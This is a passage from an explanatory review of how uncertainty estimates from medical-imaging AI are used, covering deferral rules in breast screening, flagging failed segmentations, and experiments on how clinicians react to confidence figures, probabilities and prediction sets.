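| Deferral by uncertainty | 619 | 23.7 | 6.6 |
| Double reading of the highest malignancy scores only | 911 | Similar | Similar |
| Model alone | 0 | 52.8 | Similar |

*Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, a news report by Allegretto, gives the recall and detection rates as percentages when they are per thousand, which makes them ten times too high. The detection rate cannot be 6.6%, because 332 screen-detected cancers in about 41,500 exams is only about 0.8%.

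The model would make 19% of recalls without a radiologist. This is a share of the recalled women, not of all women screened, and amounts to about 4.5 per 1,000 exams. The model would decide 381 of every 1,000 exams alone and clear about 376 of them. RSNA reports that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. If radiologists also checked the model's recalls, they would read only about five more exams per 1,000, but only the model would have read the roughly 376 exams it cleared.

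The uncertainty score separated reliable from unreliable predictions. The malignancy score's AUROC for detecting cancer was 0.96 on exams classified as certain and 0.87 on those classified as uncertain. On the certain exams, the model found 85.4% of the cancers and double reading found 88.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the exams the model was uncertain about. Cancer was present in 9.8 per 1,000 of the certain exams and 8.6 per 1,000 of the uncertain ones, or about 3.7 and 5.3 cancers per 1,000 exams overall. Double reading found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams. Estimated from the published rates, these included about 3.3 of the 3.7 in the certain group and 3.4 of the 5.3 (64%) in the uncertain group. Radiologists would therefore read the exams on which they miss the most cancers, but they would still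 be the better choice because the model's sensitivity on those exams was lower than theirs.

At the same specificity, the model found 62% of cancers and a single radiologist found 69%, according to AJMC's *AI Assisted Mammogram Readings Reduce Radiologist Workload Maintain Performance*. A model that is worse than one radiologist on average can still take over some of the work if it can identify the cases on which it is good enough.

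The comparison with the 911 exams is weaker evidence for the uncertainty score. An entropy limit of 0.61 bits, for example, is equivalent to two cut-offs on the probability, with radiologists reading every exam between 15% and 85%. The competing strategy has one cut-off, so the model can clear exams but can't recall anyone. Clearing a cancer that radiologists would have found lowers the detection rate, and the model can't make up for this by recalling women whose cancers the radiologists missed. Part of the difference between 619 and 911 exams probably comes from letting the model recall women, but the study doesn't show how much.

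The deferral rule would have missed one cancer that screening had found, an early cancer visible as small calcifications in a 52-year-old woman. One of the two original radiologists had also rated that breast normal. The test half contained only about 180 cancers, and the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from 5.5 to 7.7 per 1,000, so the rule may still detect slightly fewer cancers than the original screening.

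This was a retrospective simulation, so the model didn't affect any woman's care. The radiologists had read the exams years earlier, without knowing about the model. The study didn't measure reading time, and the remaining exams may take longer to read because dense breasts were more common among them. All the exams came from one screening unit and one manufacturer's machines.

Verboom told Allegretto that the group was planning a prospective study. A prospective trial by Elías-Cabot and colleagues has tested a related rule on 31,301 women who had mammograms between 2022 and 2024. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the design, in which exams the software rated low-risk counted as normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the others with its help. This strategy found more cancers with less work. The trial is good evidence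 that software can safely take over some normal exams in practice. However, it divided the exams by risk rather than uncertainty, and the radiologists' use of AI on the remaining exams may explain the extra cancers found.

A newer system, presented at the RSNA conference in late 2026, adds an estimate of reliability to the AI's reading of a mammogram. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value of 94.6%, meaning that 5.4% of the exams the system called normal came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, fewer than 1% of women have cancer, so calling every exam normal would give a negative predictive value above 99%. The test set must therefore have had a much higher proportion of cancers, and the 94.6% figure doesn't apply to ordinary screening.

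### When the radiologist is the uncertain one

Radiologists can also defer to the AI. Ahmadinejad, Sadighi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI-assisted decision-making in mammography screening*, let the AI decide the cases the radiologist was unsure about, which were those rated "incomplete" or "probably benign". This approach doesn't require an uncertainty estimate from the model.

Four radiologists with two to five years of experience in mammography each read 300 cases, a fifth of them cancers. They were unsure about 14% on average, ranging from 8.5% for one reader to 22.6% for another. They gave a rating before and after seeing the AI's result, and the researchers then calculated what other ways of combining the opinions would have achieved:

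| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 54.8% | 83.6% |
| Radiologist after seeing the AI's result | 59.0% | 82.4% |
| AI if the radiologist is unsure, otherwise the radiologist | 70.5% | 91.1% |
| Whichever of the two is more suspicious | 83.9% | 81.5% |
| AI alone | 80.6% | 75.4% |

The abstract attributes the 91.1% specificity to the "more suspicious" rule, but the study's recall rates fit only the version in the table. The "more suspicious" rule recalled 25.8% of cases, compared with 15.9% when the AI decided the unsure ones, and the additional cancers it found are too few to account for the difference. It would therefore be strange for this rule to have fewer false alarms.

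Letting the AI settle the unsure cases improved both measures, but the size of the gain depends on how one counts the radiologists' unsure ratings. Under the study's other way of counting, the radiologists alone had a sensitivity of 67.3%, and the rise to 70.5% with the AI was not statistically significant. The researchers also excluded all cases expert radiologists had rated "probably benign", so the truly ambiguous ones may be missing. More experienced radiologists would probably gain less, because the AI helps only if it is better than the reader on the cases the reader finds difficult.

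### Flagging failed outlines

In segmentation, a reviewer can redraw an outline instead of just accepting or rejecting it. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (Oliveira-Stahl, Schroder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether uncertainty can identify the outlines that need redrawing. The hippocampus is a brain structure that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease, so doctors want to know its volume. The researchers combined three existing programs, built by different methods and trained on different groups of people, and measured uncertainty as the entropy of the programs' average prediction in and around the outline. They counted an outline as failed if its Dice score against an expert's outline was below 0.82.

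The threshold was set on 30% of the outlines in each dataset and tested on the rest. It caught 91.7% of the failures, but only 44.2% of the flagged outlines had failed. Up to 35% of all cases went to review. At that rate, a reviewer would check 35 of every 100 outlines and find about 15 failures and 20 false alarms. One or two failures would remain among the other 65, so the failure rate would be about 2% among the accepted outlines, compared with about 17% among all 100.

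Whether this saves time depends on how quickly a reviewer can check and correct an outline compared with drawing one from scratch. The evidence is also limited. The three datasets cover 59 people, so the test set probably contained only about 14 failures, and missing one more would have lowered the share caught by about 7 percentage points. Each dataset had its own threshold, so a new hospital would need some expert outlines of its own. On a separate set of scans, the score was higher when head movement had made a scan unusable, but it didn't reliably distinguish good scans from medium ones.

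A reviewer can also check only the uncertain parts of an outline. Maganti and Gowda compared ways of selecting those parts on images of retinal blood vessels, skin lesions and bowel polyps. They fixed how much of the image would be reviewed, such as 20%, and measured what share of the wrong pixels fell in that part. In four of nine comparisons, the method with the better error-detection AUROC caught fewer errors in the reviewed part. This can happen because the AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a reviewer works at only one.

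The unit of review, meaning what the reviewer is given to look at, mattered even more. With dropout sampling on the polyp images, using the 20% budget to review fixed square blocks caught 46% of the errors, while using it to review the most uncertain small patches caught 80%. The model and its uncertainty map were the same in both cases. In a series of tests on one set of retinal images, changing the unit of review reversed the ranking of dropout sampling and the flip-and-rotate method 63% of the time. The flip-and-rotate method was usually better when both used the same number of network runs, but its average lead over the network's ordinary probabilities, which need only one run, was small.

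Another option is to train a small model to predict errors from the uncertainty map and other features. For one network on the polyp images, this raised the share of errors caught from 58% to 87%. Such a model needs labelled images from the place where it will be used. When Maganti and Gowda trained it on one dataset and applied it to another, it was significantly worse than the uncertainty alone in 7 of 18 cases and better in 8.

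Two experts each outlined the vessels in one set of retinal images. They disagreed about 5.3% of the pixels, nearly all within two pixels of a vessel's edge. On those pixels, no method was much better than chance at finding the "errors", because the right answer depended on which expert provided the reference. Sending those pixels to a third expert would add another opinion but might not make the outline more accurate.

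Judging a method by the share of errors it catches also assumes that the reviewer corrects all of them. Suppose an image of 50,000 pixels contains 1,000 wrong ones, and the 20% selected for review includes 800 of them. A perfect reviewer would leave 200 errors. A reviewer who corrects 70% of the wrong pixels in the selection but introduces errors in 1% of the correct ones there would leave 532. Maganti and Gowda found that allowing for imperfect reviewers could change which method performed best, so a hospital should measure how accurately its own reviewers make corrections before choosing a method.

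## What clinicians do when they are shown the uncertainty

Deferral can work without anyone seeing the uncertainty score, because the system only uses it to decide who reads a case. A hospital can also show the score to the clinician and leave the decision to them. Even a well-calibrated score is then useless if the clinician ignores or misreads it. The review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out that most studies test algorithms in isolation, not how radiologists work with them.

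### What counts as help

An uncertainty display helps if readers make fewer errors, or if they save time without making more. It should also reduce both over-reliance, which means following the model's wrong advice, and under-reliance, which means rejecting its correct advice.

The rate at which radiologists agree with a model doesn't show whether they follow it in the right cases. Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases, and two radiologists each follow it in 80. The first chooses those cases at random, and so accepts about 16 wrong answers (over-reliance) and rejects about 16 correct ones (under-reliance), while accepting the other 64 correct answers. The second accepts exactly the 80 correct answers.

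Readers' reported trust is an even weaker guide. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from harmless moles on magnified skin images. The clinicians worked first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanations raised reported trust by 17.5% on average. Accuracy, averaged over the two diagnoses, rose only from 72.3% to 73.2%, which could be chance. The clinicians' trust score averaged 7.55 when the AI agreed with them and 4.8 when it didn't, so trust of this kind gives no protection when the clinician and the AI make the same mistake.

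To isolate the effect of an uncertainty display, researchers have to compare the same AI with and without the display, and assign readers or cases to the two versions at random. A comparison with no AI at all mixes the effect of the display with the effect of the AI's advice. Adding an explanation at the same time as the display mixes the effects of those two. Few of the available studies avoid both problems.

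### An uncertainty map for prostate outlines

The most direct test of how clinicians use an uncertainty map comes from radiotherapy, where an oncologist outlines the region to irradiate and the organs to spare. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to auto-segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues (2025) trained networks on MRI scans of 434 patients to outline the prostate and the rectum, with ten networks per organ from cross-validation. Their map showed the standard deviation of the ten networks' probabilities at each voxel, from blue for agreement to red for strong disagreement.

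Four oncologists with seven to eighteen years of experience corrected the outlines for 35 other patients. At least four weeks later, they corrected the same original outlines again, this time with the map laid over the scan. For three of them, the median time per patient fell by 14% to 33%, from 4.5 to 3.8 minutes, from 7.0 to 6.0 minutes and from 6.0 to 4.0 minutes. The fourth estimated seven minutes per patient in both rounds.

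The oncologists also edited the prostate outlines less. Where the standard deviation was below 0.1, they changed about half as many voxels as before. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the map to draw attention to the uncertain areas. The map seems mainly to have discouraged edits where the networks agreed. The rectum outlines showed no clear trend.

The oncologists' own ratings were mixed. As a group, they were slightly less confident in their final prostate outlines when they had the map. One oncologist did not find the map helpful but had the largest change in confidence. Another became more confident about both organs.

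Rogowski and colleagues interpret the missing edits as greater trust in the network, which is plausible. But they compared the edited outlines with the network's outlines and with each other, not with an independent reference, so we don't know whether relying more on the network made the outlines better. Some edits in areas where the networks agree reflect personal preference, and skipping them saves time without making the outline worse. Others correct an error that all ten networks share, and the map could make clinicians less likely to make those corrections.

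For one patient, an oncologist's prostate outline had a Dice overlap of 0.91 with the network's outline in the first round and 0.98 in the second. The uncertainty map may have prevented unnecessary editing, or it may have led the oncologist to skip a needed correction. At least one participant also warned that inexperienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

The fixed order is another weakness. By the second round, the oncologists had more practice and had already seen every patient, and practice alone could explain the time savings. The rectum results count slightly against this, because practice or boredom should have reduced the editing there too. But the rectum outlines needed less correction, which left less room for a change. Showing the map in the first round for half of the patients and in the second for the other half would have separated its effect from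 that of practice.

The form of the map may also matter. Rogowski and colleagues used a continuous scale, but they cite a survey in which radiation oncologists and therapists preferred a map that marks each voxel as either certain or uncertain. This preference doesn't show which map leads to better outlines, though a two-level map would make the boundary of the "safe" area even more prominent.

### How radiologists use a probability

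When an AI's answer is a probability, the answer includes its uncertainty. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how 227 radiologists use these probabilities when reading chest X-rays. The radiologists read past cases with and without the AI's probabilities, and with and without the patient's clinical history. For most of them, the order was random. They gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether the patient needed treatment or further tests.

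"Accuracy" here means agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. By this standard, the AI had an AUROC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78% of the participants, although it was given only the X-ray. An ideal combination of the AI's probability with the radiologist's would have reached an AUROC of 0.88.

When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates were 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average and they took about 4% longer. The clinical history was more useful and brought their estimates 4% closer to the reference.

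The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's probability made the radiologists more accurate when it was close to zero, but less accurate than with no AI when it was in the middle of the range. They also did worse with the AI if they had been confident on their own that the abnormality was absent. An ideal reader would never do worse after seeing an additional probability, because they could ignore it.

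Agarwal and colleagues explain the losses with a simple model of how people combine evidence:

log odds after = d · (log odds before) + b · (log likelihood ratio of the AI's output)

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the AI's output favours disease. An ideal reader has b = d = 1 and counts only what the AI adds to their own reading. The model that fits the radiologists best has d close to 1 and a smaller b, so they gave the AI too little weight. In this model, they also treat the AI's output as independent of their own reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

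For example, suppose 20% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the probability at 10%, while the AI puts it at 40%. If the AI's figure reflects only the shadow that the radiologist has already judged, the right answer is still 10%. A radiologist who treats the figure as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 2.7 and arrives at 23%. Giving it half that weight (b = 0.5) leads to 15%, which is still too high.

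According to the model, counting the same evidence twice can do harm, but giving the AI too little weight can't by itself, because the reader still moves in the right direction. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. This favours deferral over display, at least for this kind of task.

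The experiment can't show whether probabilities are worse than yes-or-no advice, because no group received yes-or-no advice. When the AI put the probability of an abnormality at 50%, telling clinicians "abnormal" might have done more harm than showing them the probability. The AI was also a 2019 model, but the two mistakes concern how people combine information and could occur with a newer model.

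### Confidence shown with an explanation

Many systems combine a confidence figure with an explanation. In a randomised experiment in 2022, 220 American physicians, 132 of them radiologists, diagnosed eight chest X-ray cases with advice from a simulated AI. Each physician received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two, with a stated confidence between 65% and 94%. As an explanation, some physicians saw boxes around the important parts of the image, and the others saw a typical example of the suggested disease.

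When the advice was correct, the physicians were right 93% of the time with boxes and 85% with example images. When it was wrong, they were right only about a quarter of the time with either. The confidence figure had no measurable effect on how useful they found the advice or how sure they were of their own diagnosis. With correct advice, however, non-radiologists were more accurate with boxes than with example images only when the AI's confidence was high, and radiologists only when it was low.

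The computer picked the confidence figures at random, so they contained no information about whether the advice was correct, and physicians lost nothing by ignoring them. The experiment therefore tested whether people react to a confidence figure, not whether an informative one would help them, and it doesn't show that such figures are useless. Higher confidence also came with tighter boxes and more typical examples, and no group received the advice without a figure.

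Clinicians in the melanoma study saw the AI's certainty only in the final phase, together with the explanations. In that phase, their confidence in their own diagnosis averaged 7.82 when the AI was certain and 7.69 when it was uncertain, a statistically significant gap. In the phase before, the averages were 7.54 and 7.47, and the gap was not significant. The same moles may be difficult for both the clinicians and the AI, which would produce a gap even if the AI's certainty were hidden.

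The display can account only for the increase in the gap, from 0.07 to 0.13. This increase of 0.06 has a standard error of about 0.12, estimated from the published confidence intervals and treating the two phases as independent, so it could easily be chance. The clinicians' average trust in the AI was almost the same for certain predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). If the uncertain predictions were wrong more often, trust should have been lower for them.

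In a study published in *Radiology* in August 2026, ten readers interpreted chest images from 100 patients, first on their own and then with one of two large language models, assigned at random, according to the radiotherapy website RT Medical. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that GPT-5, which worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, which worked from the images themselves, was right 27% of the time.

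The odds that a reader used the advice well were 3.8 times as high when model confidence was higher, and about twice as high when the reader had more expertise. The result for confidence is only an association, because the researchers randomised the model but not its confidence. Confident answers may be more likely to be correct, which would make them easier to use well.

Better-written reasons for the model's suggestions reduced the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion by 21%, but raised the odds that they would accept a wrong one by 71%. In one case, the model mistook a benign-sounding tumour of the lung's lining for a soft-tissue cancer. Its argument was convincing, and four of five readers accepted the mistake. Expertise cut the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by almost half.

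### Definite or probabilistic advice

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison of advice with and without stated uncertainty, though it tested medical students choosing drugs rather than qualified clinicians reading images. Each of 257 Chinese students answered 15 questions about which of five drugs to prescribe, with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four advice formats. The advice named either one drug or the top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%, and came with or without an explanation.

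The students divided 100 percentage points among the five drugs before and after seeing the advice. The table shows the average share they finally gave to the correct drug:

| Format of the advice | AI right | AI wrong | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drug | 89.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% | 18.2% | 67.7% |
| One drug, with explanation | 95.6% | 7.3% | 72.1% |
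| Two drugs with probabilities, with explanation | 91.7% | 11.6% | 70.4% |

Without explanations, the probabilities reduced over-reliance but increased under-reliance. Students did 3.3 points worse with them when the AI was right and 7.8 points better when it was wrong. Because the AI was right nearly three times as often as it was wrong, the two effects almost cancelled out. If students reacted the same way to other models, probabilities would be better than definite advice only when the model's accuracy was below about 70%.

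Khanna and colleagues also calculated how accurate an AI would have to be to justify the way the students changed their answers. When unexplained advice was correct, students who saw one drug acted as if the AI were right 90% of the time, while those who saw probabilities acted as if it were right 78% of the time. The AI's true accuracy was 73%, so the probabilities brought the students' reliance much closer to the right level.

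The paper's own conclusion is more negative. It emphasises that explanations of wrong advice lowered scores more when the advice was probabilistic (6.6 points) than when it was definite (3.1 points). But the difference of 3.5 points has a standard error of about 3.2, so it could be due to chance. Even with explanations, students who received wrong advice did better if it came with probabilities (11.6%) than if it named one drug (7.3%). The stronger argument against probabilities is that, when explanations were included, students did better overall with definite advice, by a statistically significant 1.7 points.

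The probabilistic format not only states the AI's uncertainty but also names a second drug, which is sometimes right when the first is wrong. Part of the 7.8 points may therefore come from the extra suggestion rather than the warning that the AI was unsure.

### Sets and lists of possible answers

Prediction sets also combine alternatives with a signal of uncertainty. A conformal set is longer when the model is less confident, so its length is the signal. Two experiments from 2024 tested such sets on everyday tasks with online participants, not clinicians.

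In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) recruited 450 people for three tasks: naming objects in photographs shown for about a fifth of a second, recognising emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. One group had no help, another always saw the model's three most likely answers, and a third saw conformal sets. The sets and the lists of three were designed to contain the right answer equally often.

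Conformal sets led to the highest accuracy on all three tasks. For emotions, participants were right 59.1% of the time with the sets and 55.4% with lists of three answers. The sets had no consistent effect on speed. They helped most when they contained only one answer. They were shorter than the lists, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 answers, which may explain part of their advantage. When the researchers used a less efficient procedure that made the sets for emotions slightly longer, accuracy fell to 56.9%.

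The experiment had no group that saw only the model's best guess, which would have been a demanding comparison. On the emotion task, that guess was right 67.2% of the time, so participants with conformal sets would have done better by always accepting it. The same was true for classifying names. People working with the model did better than the model alone only on the photographs.

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, compared conformal sets with two other displays, the model's best guess and a list of ten answers. On easy images, conformal sets were no better than the other displays and sometimes worse. On images the researchers had corrupted to make them unlike the calibration images, the sets were more helpful, especially when they were short. This is encouraging because people need the most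 help with unfamiliar images, although the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to those images.

*Conformal Prediction for ECG Interpretation* (Folgado, Famiglini and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of diagnostic advice in a test with 62 cardiologists. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity, so the task was diagnostic but didn't involve imaging. One group received a single diagnosis and the other a set of possible diagnoses. The sets significantly improved accuracy. The difference was 0.53 standard deviations for complex cases and 0.67 for cardiologists with less than ten years of experience. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average cardiologist given sets did better on complex cases than about 70% of those given a single diagnosis.

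The researchers simulated the AI in this experiment. A real system's sets could be longer or miss the right diagnosis more often, which might reduce the benefit.

An experiment with radiologists provides contrary evidence. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. A control group had no AI, while the others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

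Compared with no AI, accuracy rose by 12.2 percentage points with the step-by-step argument, 5.0 with a single diagnosis and 2.5 with the list. Only the first gain was statistically significant. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists repeated its error most often with the list. They gave the wrong diagnosis at the top of the list in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the accompanying explanation was also wrong. They gave the AI's wrong answer in 25% to 31% of cases with a single diagnosis and in 30% with the step-by-step argument.

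Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete, so readers stop looking for others. This may be true, but the wrong cases also differed between the groups. GPT-4 produced each format separately, and its main diagnosis was wrong in seven of the 20 lists, five of the single diagnoses and four of the step-by-step arguments. In some of the cases that only the list got wrong, radiologists may tend to make the same mistake unaided, and the study would still count them as following the advice. On the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the step-by-step argument no longer had a significant advantage.

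The lists also differed from conformal sets in always containing five diagnoses, so the radiologists couldn't tell from the length whether a case was clear or obscure. Cresswell and colleagues found that fixed-length lists were less useful than sets that could shrink to one answer. The radiology result is therefore better evidence against long fixed-length lists than against prediction sets in general. Testing conformal sets with radiologists would require a model that produces both formats from the same prediction, so that its errors fall on the same cases.

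### The studies side by side

In five of these experiments, readers of medical images saw either a measure of uncertainty or a list of alternatives. The sixth, on language models, related model confidence to how well readers used the advice. The other four, marked in the table, are less direct evidence for radiology.

| Study | Design | Participants | Display | Compared with | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
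| Rogowski and colleagues | Same cases twice, fixed order | 4 oncologists | Uncertainty map | Same outlines without the map | Three were faster; fewer prostate edits; accuracy not measured |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Mostly random order | 227 radiologists | Probabilities | No AI | No average gain; worse when the AI was uncertain |
| Chest X-ray experiment of 2022 | Randomised | 220 physicians | Random confidence figure with an explanation | Higher or lower figures | No measurable effect on physicians' own confidence |
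| Chanda and colleagues | Three phases, fixed order | 116 clinicians | Certainty with an explanation | Same AI without either | Trust equal for certain and uncertain predictions |
| *Radiology* study reported by AuntMinnie | Alone, then with a randomly assigned model | 10 readers | Language model's advice | Higher or lower model confidence | Better use of advice when the model was confident |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Randomised | 101 radiologists | List of five diagnoses | Single diagnosis | Wrong advice followed more often |
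| Folgado and colleagues | Two groups, simulated AI | 62 cardiologists (**not imaging**) | Set of diagnoses | Single diagnosis | More accurate |
| Khanna and colleagues | Randomised | 257 medical students (**not imaging**) | Two drugs with probabilities | One drug | Less harm from wrong advice, less benefit from correct advice |
| Cresswell and colleagues | Randomised | 450 online participants (**not clinicians**) | Conformal sets | Always three answers | More accurate |
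| Zhang and colleagues | Online experiment | Online participants (**not clinicians**) | Conformal sets | Best guess or ten answers | Better on unfamiliar images only |

None of these studies measured patient outcomes. The participants worked on past cases, exam questions or everyday tasks, so their decisions did not affect anyone's treatment. A mistake made in a study would also not always harm a patient in practice, because a colleague or a later test may catch it, and some mistakes would not change the treatment.

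Even a trial that only counted diagnostic errors would have to be large. Suppose radiologists using an AI make a wrong diagnosis in 8% of cases, and an uncertainty display lowers this to 7%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, a trial would need about 10,900 patients with the display and the same number without it. It would need more if each radiologist read many of the cases, because the same reader tends to make similar errors.
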